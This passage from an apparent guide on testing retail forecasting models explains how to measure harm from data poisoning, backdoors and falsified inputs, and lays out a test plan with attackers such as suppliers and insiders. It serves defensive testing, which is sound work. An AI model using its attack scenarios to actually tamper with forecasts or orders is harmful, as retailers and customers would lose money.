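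Testers must also measure the damage in money, by running the false forecasts through the ordering program. Suppose a shop orders for six days at a time and correctly forecasts sales of 100 cartons a day. An attack that raises the forecast by 20 on three days and lowers it by 20 on the other three has a mean absolute error (MAE) of 20, but the six-day total is still 600, so the order doesn't change. Raising every day's forecast by 5 gives an MAE of only 5 but adds 30 cartons to the order. An attacker trying to maximise MAE would prefer the first change, which does no harm. Tramèr and colleagues found the same kind of mistake in tests of image defences, where attacks optimised a measure that didn't match the attacker's real goal.

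Clean error shows what the defence costs when nobody attacks. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues express the effect of a defence as a percentage gain:

gain = 100 × (error without defence − error with defence) / error without defence

A retailer needs to know how a defence changes forecast error on both attacked and clean data. If a defence reduces the attacked error from 40 to 30, the gain is 25%. If it raises the clean error from 10 to 11, the gain on clean data is −10%. For backdoors, testers should compare the triggered forecast with real sales, because a forecast can do well on the FDER score described earlier and still be wrong in a different direction.

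A single score for a detector can hide which kind of mistake has increased. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues report that selective timing of the simplest attack on household electricity data lowered a detector's F1 score from 0.369 to 0.165, and conclude that their attack is harder to detect. But they also write that the detector caught a large fraction of attacks and wrongly flagged many clean readings. More false alarms would waste staff time without letting more attacks through.

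Testers should instead report the share of attacks caught and the number of false alarms at several alarm thresholds. Measuring a very low false-alarm rate takes a lot of clean data. If a detector raises no false alarms on 30,000 independent windows, the retailer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.01%. Overlapping windows aren't independent, so the retailer would need more of them.

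Computing time affects both the defence and the test. A defence is no use if it delays the forecasts past the ordering deadline. Poisoning tests are especially slow because the testers may have to retrain the model after every change to the attack. If training takes two hours, 40 rounds of retraining take more than three days.

### Splitting the data by date

Researchers often split records at random into training and test sets. With a forecaster, this gives the model information from the future. If the retailer puts a random 20% of the oat-milk model's 84-day examples in the test set, about 96% of them have a neighbour in the training set that starts one day earlier or later. That neighbour shares 27 of the 28 days the model has to predict. The clean error will look too low, and the model may appear to resist false inputs better than it would in use.

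A split by date avoids this. The retailer could train on windows whose last outcome falls on or before 31 August, then forecast September. The test inputs can include August sales, which the retailer would know by then. But the retailer must calculate alarm thresholds and any averages used to scale the data without September's figures.

Splitting the data by date creates another problem, because customers' habits may change between August and September. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues avoided this by splitting at random, which suited their records of loans and houses but doesn't suit overlapping windows of daily sales.

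A retailer can separate the two effects by running the model four times over the same dates, on clean and falsified records, each with and without the defence. The errors below are invented and apply to one targeted product in September.

| | Clean records | Falsified records |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 14 | 40 |
| Defence | 15 | 20 |

The attack adds 26 to the error without the defence and 5 with it. The defence itself adds 1 on clean records. If the clean error in August was 10, comparing the attacked, undefended September forecast with August would overstate the attack's effect as 30, because 4 of that increase came from natural change.

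"Clean" here means the records before the testers altered them, which may already contain errors or an undiscovered attack. Everything else should be identical in the four runs, including the starting parameters and the random numbers used in training. The testers should then repeat all four with other random numbers and other dates, including December. Clean runs over the same moments would have shown how much harm Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues' selective attack did.

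To test a model that places orders, a retailer needs a simulated shop as well as past sales records. If an attack empties the shelf in the test, the records don't show which customers would have bought another brand or come back later. The clean and attacked runs need to use the same simulated customers.

### A test plan for a retailer

The table sets out a possible test for a hypothetical retailer with 1,000 shops that orders every day and retrains its forecaster every Sunday. The limits in the table are examples. A real retailer should base its limits on its own costs and set them before seeing any results.

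| Attacker | Access | Goal | Defence | Measures | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Delivery dates and promotion plans for its own goods | Make the retailer order 50% too much | Order limit, and a call to a number on file | Money lost; delay to genuine changes | Loss below €500 per attack; no genuine change waits more than a day |
| Rival seller | 400 fake web orders at €3 each | Overstock one product in five shops | Forecaster trained with noise | Error and money lost at those shops; clean error | Loss at least halved; clean error up by no more than 1% |
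| Hacker in a carrier's feed | All arrival times from one carrier | Hide late deliveries until shelves are empty | Comparison with warehouse gate scans | Attacks caught before the next order; false alarms | At least 90% caught; no more than 10 false alarms a day |
| Insider who poisons one forecast | 1% of stored sales figures | Lower the forecast for the December promotion | Trimming checked against audited records | Change in that forecast; genuine promotions removed | Forecast within 5% of the clean run; no confirmed promotion removed |
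| Insider who plants a backdoor | Stored and live sales in 30 shops | Make a trigger produce a false slump | TimeGuard | Error after the trigger; clean error; training time | Error within 10% of the clean run; training finishes overnight |
| None | None | None | All defences together | Cost, false alarms and computing time, with promotions and a strike included | Cost up by no more than 1%; forecasts ready before the ordering deadline |

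In every row with an attacker, the testers know the defence and use matched runs over the same dates. A good result counts as a pass only if the attack met the checks above. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and the testers should improve the attack and try again.

People who did not build the defence should also attack it. Carlini and colleagues point out that designers easily convince themselves their work is sound, especially after standard attacks have failed. They also warn against testing only with the attack used in training, since a model can become good at resisting that one method. At least one test attack should therefore work in a different way, and several versions of PGD are not enough because they are nearly the same attack.

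The testers also need to attack enough products. If a defence fails for 5% of products, a test on 20 randomly chosen products has a 36% chance of missing every failure. With 59 products, the chance falls to about 5%. Rare promotions and new products need their own tests, because a random sample will contain few of them.

The retailer should test each defence against the attacks separately before testing the defences together. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. An alarm that rejects genuine promotions could similarly undo the benefit of a good forecaster, and the retailer would see this only in the last row of the table.

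### How the plan compares with NIST's guidance

NIST's taxonomy of attacks can help a retailer find gaps in such a plan. The supplier, the rival and the carrier's hacker use evasion when they falsify live inputs. If the retailer later trains on those records, the attacks also become poisoning, so the testers should continue those runs past the next Sunday. The two insiders' attacks cover targeted poisoning and backdoors.

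The plan has no row for poisoning that makes all forecasts worse. The retailer could add one to confirm that its ordinary accuracy monitoring catches such poisoning before the false records affect many orders.

NIST warns that many defences have experimental support but no proof, which is a good reason to retest them whenever the model or the defence changes. Its taxonomy of attacks and defences doesn't specify how many attack steps a retailer should run, which dates it should compare or how much money it can afford to lose. The detailed checks in this section come mainly from research on image classifiers, and Carlini and colleagues advise against following their list mechanically. A retailer has to adapt the checks to its own forecasters and choose its own pass conditions.
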